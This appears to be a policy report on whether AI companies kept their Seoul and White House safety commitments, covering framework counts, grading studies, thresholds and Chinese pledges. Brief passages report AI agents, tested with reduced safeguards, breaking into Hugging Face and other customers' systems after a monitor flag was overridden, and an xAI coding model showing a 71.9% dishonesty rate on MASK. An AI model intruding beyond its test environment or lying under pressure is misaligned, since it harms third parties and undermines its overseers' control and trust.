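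This reply is convincing for Europe, where a general law was already on its way and the frameworks made it more precise. It is less convincing for the United States as a whole, where companies made their first promises to the White House in July 2023 and Congress had passed nothing comparable more than three years later. Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted sooner without those promises. The evidence so far suggests that pledges help shape laws where a government already wants to pass one, but don't create the will to pass one.

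Even where the political will exists, the result has been regional law. States have not yet gone on to make an agreement with one another, although Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Brussels was interested in a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

### Where the three views disagree on the facts

People's choice between relying on companies, insisting on a treaty and using pledges to prepare for law depends partly on how much they trust companies and governments. But it also depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

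- Did the companies keep their promises? If most did so without any threat of punishment, the case for relying on them is stronger. If they published frameworks but didn't follow them, pledges may still be useful as drafts for a law.
- Do the promises cover the right companies? A few companies can do the work of a treaty only if they include everyone able to build the most dangerous models. Gaps in the United States or Europe are ones that domestic law could fill, but a gap in China would probably require an agreement between governments.
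- Do the promises survive competition? A company may keep a cheap promise for years and drop it when a rival gets ahead. If that happens regularly, only a penalty will hold the agreement together, and for companies in different countries several governments would have to impose it.
- Have such arrangements worked before? Other industries have tried to restrain themselves, sometimes with a government ready to step in and sometimes without one. If their agreements lasted only when a law stood behind them, that would count against relying on AI companies alone.

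## Whether the signatories published the frameworks they promised

By March 2025, a month after the deadline, nine of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had published a finished safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft. IBM and Samsung had released papers on related subjects, while Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had released nothing. Magic and NVIDIA, which signed later, also had frameworks. METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one, including xAI.

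The count was still twelve in December 2025, according to a copy of METR's comparison in Longterm Wiki's *METR's analysis of 12 companies*. The deadline seems to have hurried companies that already meant to publish, several of which did so only days before the Paris summit. But the companies that missed it felt little pressure to catch up. MiniMax and 01.AI have a partial excuse because officials added them to the list of signatories three days before the summit, though by December they had had ten months to publish.

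xAI took the longest to finish. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, six months after the Paris summit and more than three months after its own deadline. On 30 December, xAI (2025) replaced it with a version written to comply with California's SB 53.

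### The missing frameworks in late 2026

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named eight signatories that had no framework for severe risks. There is no sign that any of them has published one since, though the evidence is more recent for some than for others.

| Signatory | What it had published by December 2025 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Nothing | Still nothing by 3 June 2026 |
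| Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai | Nothing | Still nothing by 3 June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | Still nothing in early 2026 |
| IBM | A summary of its existing AI governance practices | December 2025 |
| Samsung | A safety framework for AI that runs on devices | December 2025 |

The June date comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The early 2026 date comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI. Twelve of twenty is therefore still the best count, nearly twenty-two months after the deadline.

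Mistral's absence is the most surprising, because it has signed the whole of the EU's Code of Practice. If it has a model that poses systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a safety framework. But the Code requires it to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has given the office a framework, and even a complete one would not fulfil its Seoul promise unless it was published.

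### Why the counts differ

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reached a harsher verdict than METR. Shortly after the Paris summit, it graded the sixteen original signatories and concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, divides The Midas Project's results into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short.

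METR lists frameworks from ten of those sixteen companies, including xAI's draft. METR counts documents, whereas the Midas Project judged whether each company had done everything the Seoul text asks for. Meta, for example, published on time and is on METR's list, but the Midas Project put it among the ten that failed.

It is less clear whether to count IBM and Samsung. In March 2025, METR (2025) described what they had published as "similar documents", but it later listed them separately from the twelve. Including them would raise the count to fourteen of twenty. Leaving them out seems right, because the companies promised a framework focused on severe risks and neither document is one.

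### What the twelve documents contain

A company can publish a framework on time but leave out the most important parts. In Seoul, the companies promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below them. METR checked the twelve frameworks for these elements in December 2025. The table shows its findings alongside the overall scores from the SaferAI study.

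| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
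| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had a framework with all three elements. Some have since revised their frameworks, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

A company with a "No" in the table may still have kept its promise. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in several ways, and NVIDIA scores risks by their likelihood, severity and observability instead of listing dangerous capabilities. Cohere's omissions are harder to reconcile with what it signed. Its framework covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but leaves out nuclear weapons and models that act autonomously because Cohere considers research into those dangers still immature.

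SaferAI's researchers went into much more detail. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), giving 780 scores in all. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

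The median company scored 18%. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, and none promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best commitment among its peers on each criterion. Such a company might take its testing schedule from Anthropic, its methods for drawing out a model's full abilities from OpenAI, and its security measures from Amazon, whose framework describes them over nearly three pages.

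| Dimension | Median | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

This is probably the study's most useful result, because a company can't easily call a commitment impossible when a competitor has already made it. It can more fairly object that nuclear engineers had decades to develop their methods. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from banks and airlines without any new science. In risk analysis, even the combined company would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has a good method yet. The 54% score covers only written promises, and no company has shown that it could carry them all out together.

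### Thresholds, audits and the power to say no

The *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies, seven of which signed in Seoul. Of those seven, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai have not. The other two companies, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, never signed. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

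The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to replace loose wording with ones that outsiders could measure. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party review, but told Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up some way of auditing its framework.

Its findings on decision authority are more worrying, because a threshold achieves little if nobody can enforce it. OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risks. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that senior executives wanted. The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

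### How far to trust the scores

All three groups that graded the companies want stricter AI safety practices, and each has a stake in the subject. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third in SaferAI's study. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence. Its index has 37 indicators, including whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. These two indicators affect the overall grade but not the grade for safety frameworks.

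The index and the SaferAI study also overlap. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, though its own panel did the grading. When both find the frameworks weak, their agreement is therefore less evidence than two independent studies would provide.

The scores also depend on what each rater counts. SaferAI's researchers graded only what each framework contains, so a company with careful testing and a short document would do badly, while a company that set its thresholds far too high could do well. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in their study, but another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also considered research and testing. The index gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks even though it hadn't published one, largely because the panel took Chinese regulation into account. xAI, which had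 published a framework, scored only one step higher.

A low score is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise. The six signatories that have published no framework have broken theirs, and a framework without any threshold is hard to reconcile with paragraph II. But most of the marks companies lost were for vagueness or for omitting practices the Seoul text never mentions, such as appointing an executive risk officer. Because the companies promised so little, one could score 20% and still have done what it promised.

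### Could an outsider tell that a model had crossed a threshold?

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains an unusually clear threshold. To release a model, xAI requires a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a public test. The test puts a question to a model neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

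Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new model for programmers. Readers could see from the two documents that the model was over the limit, and anyone with access to it could have run the test to check.

xAI released the model anyway. It reasoned that the result raised no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. The threshold has no exception for coding models, however, and in the same model card xAI acknowledges that people can use this one for general chat. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with a model that carries out tasks by itself. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI never directly acknowledged the breach. The company kept the same threshold in its December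 framework.

The same document has another threshold that outsiders can't check. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal xAI test. Keeping the questions private is sensible, since publishing them could help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself is even harder to verify. A model crosses the threshold if it helps produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if this pace continues for several months. An outsider applying this rule would first need to know how long the step from o1 to o3 took. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December, then announced o3 two weeks later and released it in April 2025. A fifth of the interval is between three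 days and six weeks, depending on which dates one uses.

OpenAI presumably means the pace of its internal research, which only OpenAI can measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly complains that OpenAI has defined neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months". It adds that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 report for which OpenAI used no external evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) concluded that none of the new models had reached even the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement.

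## Whether the companies acted as they had promised

The companies promised in Seoul to publish a framework. Most of their other promises concern what they do before a model goes on sale, and the public sees only part of that.

The broadest measurement of the companies' conduct covers the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024, ten of which also signed the Seoul commitments. It splits the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, and whether it restricts access to model weights to staff who need them. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of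 the 480 answers and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 criteria, and Apple did worst with four, though it had signed a year later than the first group. The ten companies that also signed in Seoul scored as follows:

| Company | Share of criteria met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
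| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| NVIDIA | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection AI | 37% |

Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights. The average was 17% if the software company Palantir scored zero and 23% if it got full marks, and the paper reports both scores. At least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that counted toward this score. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every danger the commitments list, and only those two could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically.

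A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that it had broken one. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights. Some low scorers barely develop models, so they have few weights to guard. The scoring was lenient in other respects. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores therefore show how much evidence of good conduct each company was willing to publish. Finding out whether a company broke its word requires examining particular cases.

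### Early access for British testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to test new models. Accounts differ on what the companies promised the institute.

The UK government's statement after the session on testing records that the companies "recognised the importance" of working with governments on tests, but it contains no promise to hand over a model. The chair's summary of the summit, also from the UK government, is stronger, recording that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. Infosecurity Magazine counted eight companies that had agreed to this, while the Ada Lovelace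 Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) named four: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to TIME, Sunak had obtained a promise of early access from three chief executives months before the summit.

By May 2024, three of the four companies had not given the institute the access it had asked for. Those three broke the agreement within about six months if Sunak described it accurately, but not if the session statement records everything they agreed to. Sunak had a reason to make his summit's results sound impressive, but the companies don't seem to have corrected him. The three probably failed to honor an informal understanding, though nobody can point to a published sentence that they violated.

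Access to models later improved. Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024) reported that one of the models came from OpenAI. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its researchers still don't learn how companies train their models, which limits what the tests can reveal.

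A second interruption came in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which the companies had launched on 22 September. An American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), but the institute has no legal power to demand it.

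Neither company broke its Seoul commitments by complying. The commitments refer to a company's home government, which for both is the American one, and do not promise access to anyone else's testers. But the episode shows that a company's understanding with a foreign government offers little assurance when its own government objects.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat its rivals on industry tests by "meaningful margins". It published no report on the model's safety. Within days it had made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. TIME traced what happened next:

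- On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental". Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual report on a new model, when the full version launched.
- On 16 April, Google published an eight-page model card with a brief section on safety.
- On 28 April, it added a 17-page document with details of the tests. These had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.
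- On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its international pledges.

In the letter, which the campaign group PauseAI (2025) published, the signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust". They relied mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, in which companies promised to explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks. They also wanted Google to say when it would publish safety reports for future models and to stop using the word "experimental" to postpone them.

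Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It said Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, as had three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said it had given the institute the model only after release.

Google has a good defence on paragraph I, the promise to assess a model before release. It says it did so, nobody has shown otherwise, and the text requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Its record on paragraph VIII is worse, because in April it hadn't answered questions from Fortune (2025) about whether any government had tested the model, and it didn't identify its outside testers until August. In its briefing on the case, PauseAI similarly accused Google of breaking the spirit of paragraph I but the letter of paragraph VIII.

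Paragraph VIII has no deadline and doesn't require a separate explanation for each model, but an explanation that arrives five months late, and only after a public accusation, is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency. The White House commitments support the complaint more directly, because in them Google promised to publish a report, including its safety tests, on every significant new model it released. That promise had no deadline either, but Google kept it only after hundreds of millions of people could already use the model.

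The British government, which had announced the Seoul commitments, avoided saying whether Google had complied, and the company's only penalty was bad publicity. The technology minister Feryal Clark, when asked about it in Parliament, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". Clark (2025), in *Google*, also welcomed the company's latest framework but made no finding about Gemini.

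Google wasn't the only company with gaps in its safety reporting. Nolan (2025) noted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Meta had published only a brief model card for Llama 4 and that OpenAI had issued no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI's British director said the group had singled out Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

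### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. About a week later, OpenAI said that its own models, including one it hadn't yet released, were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been testing the models with their safeguards deliberately reduced.

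According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which covered OpenAI's technical account, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents also got into systems used by customers of other companies.

OpenAI did not clearly break any of its promises. The White House commitments include testing what models can do in cyberattacks, and OpenAI was running such a test when the harm occurred. Reducing safeguards is a normal part of these tests, because testers learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks during development only "as appropriate", and its security promises cover protecting model weights from theft, not keeping a model inside its test environment.

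OpenAI's framework had the same gap. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, but requires them during development only for models that reach the more extreme "Critical" level. Paragraph VI of the Seoul text is a better basis for criticism because it requires clear responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the framework. Leaving the decision on 27 June to on-call staff may have fallen short of that requirement, but the paragraph is too general to settle whether it did.

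The Seoul commitments therefore did little to prevent this incident, which was not a clear violation of them. They were written mainly for cases in which a company releases a dangerous model or a thief steals one. The White House accord of September 2026 does cover incidents like this one.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Companies have also rewritten promises after making them. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. This was the best-known promise of its kind and a template for the strongest part of the Seoul text.

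Anthropic had already loosened the promise by October 2024. A footnote in that month's version of its safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

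Version 3.0, from February 2026, went much further. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts many of the most demanding safeguards in the second category. The company no longer promises to stop on its own, but it would consider a delay if it believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was serious. In place of the old promise, it promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them.

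Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also said that some safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, may be beyond any single company. Tests had been less decisive than the company expected, and it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in an interview that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

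Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, was a fairly sympathetic critic. He thought the change showed that safety methods were not keeping up with the models, and he worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A harsher objection is that a company is most tempted to release a dangerous model when its rivals are close behind, and a promise to stop only when it has a comfortable lead would not apply in that situation.

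Anthropic's old promise might have done little for public safety if only Anthropic had kept it. But other companies and governments had treated it as evidence that a developer would accept a firm limit. They learned in February 2026 that the promise would last only as long as Anthropic thought it useful. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run, although its policy no longer required it to.

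### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 addresses the same pressure more narrowly. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

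Suppose a rival releases a model that readily helps amateurs make a known pathogen. Anyone can now get this help, so OpenAI might reason that its own strict filter, which also blocks some legitimate biologists, no longer prevents much harm. The clause would let OpenAI loosen the filter after saying so.

The argument is reasonable for one company at one moment, but it works badly when several companies use it. If three careful developers each loosen their filters because of the same careless one, each can truthfully say that it added little risk. But amateurs then have four sources of help instead of one, and fixing the careless developer's model no longer solves the problem. The rule that OpenAI must stay safer than the rival limits how far it can loosen its filters, but it also makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend on how the worst company in the market behaves.

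### Does the Seoul text allow these changes?

The preamble to the Seoul commitments lets companies change their approach if they explain why. This covers new tests, different safeguards and probably new thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their reasons for the changes they made.

The preamble allows companies to change only how they meet the commitments. It is less clear that this covers dropping the rule in paragraph IV that a company continues developing and deploying a model only if it judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold, because that rule is itself one of the commitments.

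OpenAI's clause is probably compatible with this. A footnote to the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by "other relevant risk factors", and the risk a competitor has already created could be one. OpenAI would still be promising not to add a meaningful amount of severe risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is harder to defend. Under it, Anthropic may go ahead with a model because its rivals are doing so, even if the danger is serious, so the company no longer has the process that paragraph IV describes. Anthropic could reply that it still assesses each model and publishes the result, and that it has never released one whose risks it considered intolerable. If so, it has so far acted as it promised, but it has dropped the written rule it promised to maintain. None of the governments at the Seoul summit appears to have objected.

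### When companies did hold back

Some of the companies' conduct fits their promises well. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, including filters for dangerous questions about biology, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. In April 2026 it announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Anthropic gave the British institute access, and the institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Olson (2026) wrote in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Microsoft, Google's parent company and xAI had also agreed to give American officials early access to new models.

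None of this proves that a pledge changed what a company did. A company might hold a model back because it fears lawsuits, wants to please a government, lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or would have been cautious anyway. With Mythos, the danger was cyberattacks, and Anthropic's framework had no threshold for those, so it did not oblige the company to keep the model private. Anthropic may have acted from the same concern for safety that led it to sign the pledges, in which case the pledges did not cause its caution.

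The White House study supports the same conclusion. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September, although both groups had more than fifteen months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, comparing signatories with other companies would exaggerate the effect of signing.

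The effects of a law are easier to study than those of a pledge, because a law applies only in some places and researchers can compare a company's conduct there with its conduct elsewhere. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by four companies, examines how often models reached Europe late and whether regulation was the reason. A pledge covers a company's conduct everywhere, so researchers can't make the same comparison.

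More convincing evidence would be a decision that a company had described in advance, that put it at a disadvantage, and that can be traced to the promise through its records. The release of Claude Opus 4 comes closest. Anthropic had written down what it would do if it couldn't rule out a particular danger, and when it couldn't, it did most of what it had written. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The policy seems to have affected what Anthropic did, but Anthropic may also have changed the policy because the release was approaching. To distinguish these effects, outsiders would need each company to report regularly and publicly on what it did differently because it had signed, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

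## Whether the signatories are the companies that matter, in China and elsewhere

Company pledges can replace a treaty only if the signatories include every company able to build the most capable models.

The table compares the signatories with seventeen leading developers. These are the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, the nine Chinese developers counted by the research firm SemiAnalysis (three companies are in both groups), and Amazon and Xiaomi, whose models did well in rankings in late 2026.

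| | Signed the Seoul commitments | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the best closed models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | |
| Other leading developers | Amazon, Meta, MiniMax, Mistral AI, xAI, Zhipu | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent, Xiaomi |
| Left the race | Inflection AI, 01.AI | |
| Other signatories | Cohere, G42, IBM, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | |

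Nine of the seventeen leading developers signed, and all eight that didn't are Chinese.

Inflection and 01.AI had largely given up on frontier models before they joined. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in January 2025 that it would stop training the largest models, and officials added it to the list of signatories the following month. Both companies broke their promise to publish a framework, but this matters much less for safety than Zhipu's failure to publish one.

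Microsoft and NVIDIA also supply other developers with data centres and chips. The Seoul text covers only a company's own models, so neither company promised to stop supplying a developer that ignores the commitments.

### How far behind the missing companies are

Moonshot is the most important company missing from the list. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its main index. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Meta's new Muse Wonder and models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek also ranked below Kimi, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

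Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
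|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so "about three months behind" applies to early December. Moonshot was only two months behind when it released the weights. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

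Suppose Anthropic had decided that Claude Fable 5.1, the model whose score Kimi matched, was too dangerous to release. If Moonshot had kept to its schedule, the signatories' restraint would have delayed the release of a model with that score by about two months, and anyone could then have downloaded it.

That estimate is rough. A general score doesn't measure how much a model helps with weapons. As Raschka points out, companies may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is wider. Moonshot has also been following an approach that others had already shown to work, so it might have taken longer if the leaders had stopped.

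Moonshot did take one precaution of the kind the Seoul commitments ask for. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and reduced that ability before releasing the weights. Moonshot has not signed the Seoul commitments, so it could skip this step next time without violating them.

### How three Chinese companies came to sign

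The people who drafted the Seoul commitments knew they needed Chinese companies and approached several before the summit. Only Zhipu agreed. Singer thinks the others did not necessarily lack interest, though he doesn't say why they didn't agree. Zhipu was then a start-up with the third-largest share of the Chinese market for business customers.

Zhipu's chief executive drew attention to the company's signature at a Beijing conference in June 2024, according to Concordia AI. Chief executives of companies that hadn't signed sounded at least as worried about extreme risks. The head of Baichuan compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and the head of Moonshot raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own.

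By the time MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, all three Chinese signatories had also signed a domestic pledge.

### The Chinese commitments compared with Seoul's

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, announced the pledge. Moonshot, StepFun and Xiaomi were not among the seventeen.

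| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release, and "as appropriate" before and during training | Before every release or update, using specialist testers |
| Thresholds | A level at which a severe risk would be intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which the text doesn't define |
| Holding a model back | No development or release in the extreme | Nothing |
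| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of training data, user data and infrastructure, with a plan for responding to incidents |
| Open-weight models | Nothing specific | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and enough resources | A designated leader and a specialised safety team |
| Openness | A published safety framework by February 2025, and an account of how outsiders take part | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
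| Research | Better risk assessment, thresholds and mitigations | Risks from new uses such as AI agents and robots, with published findings |

The Chinese text is firmer in places. It requires tests before updates as well as before a first release, and it addresses open-weight models, which the Seoul text leaves out even though several of its signatories publish weights. But it lacks the central part of the Seoul text. A company could discover that its model helps amateurs make a pathogen, mention the risk in the model's documentation, and release it without breaking any of the six commitments. The text doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, and its testing instructions emphasise reasoning and performance in fields such as health care, finance and law.

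Singer suggests that the Chinese authorities were trying to show that they welcomed AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, and may have found red lines too restrictive. He also gives a reason to take the pledge seriously, which is that the same alliance organised a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations later fed into Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

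### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a government-backed network of research institutions released a revised version of the pledge. The revision, described in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), kept the first five commitments unchanged and added a seventh, to participate in international discussions of AI safety. The sixth now asked companies to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but no longer mentioned agents and robots. Five more companies signed, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, but none was a leading developer of AI models.

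A new website also listed 43 practices through which companies were carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about what any particular company did. They showed what kinds of safety measures exist in the industry, but not, for example, whether DeepSeek had tested whether its latest model could help with cyberattacks.

Observers disagree about whether some companies had backed away from their commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". Others say the "second round" was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed because the work was still to come, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out their original promises.

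The opposing account is probably right about the signatures. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original seventeen, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek withdrew or refused to sign again. But the opposing account overstates the importance of the disclosures, which were too general to show that any company had kept its promises.

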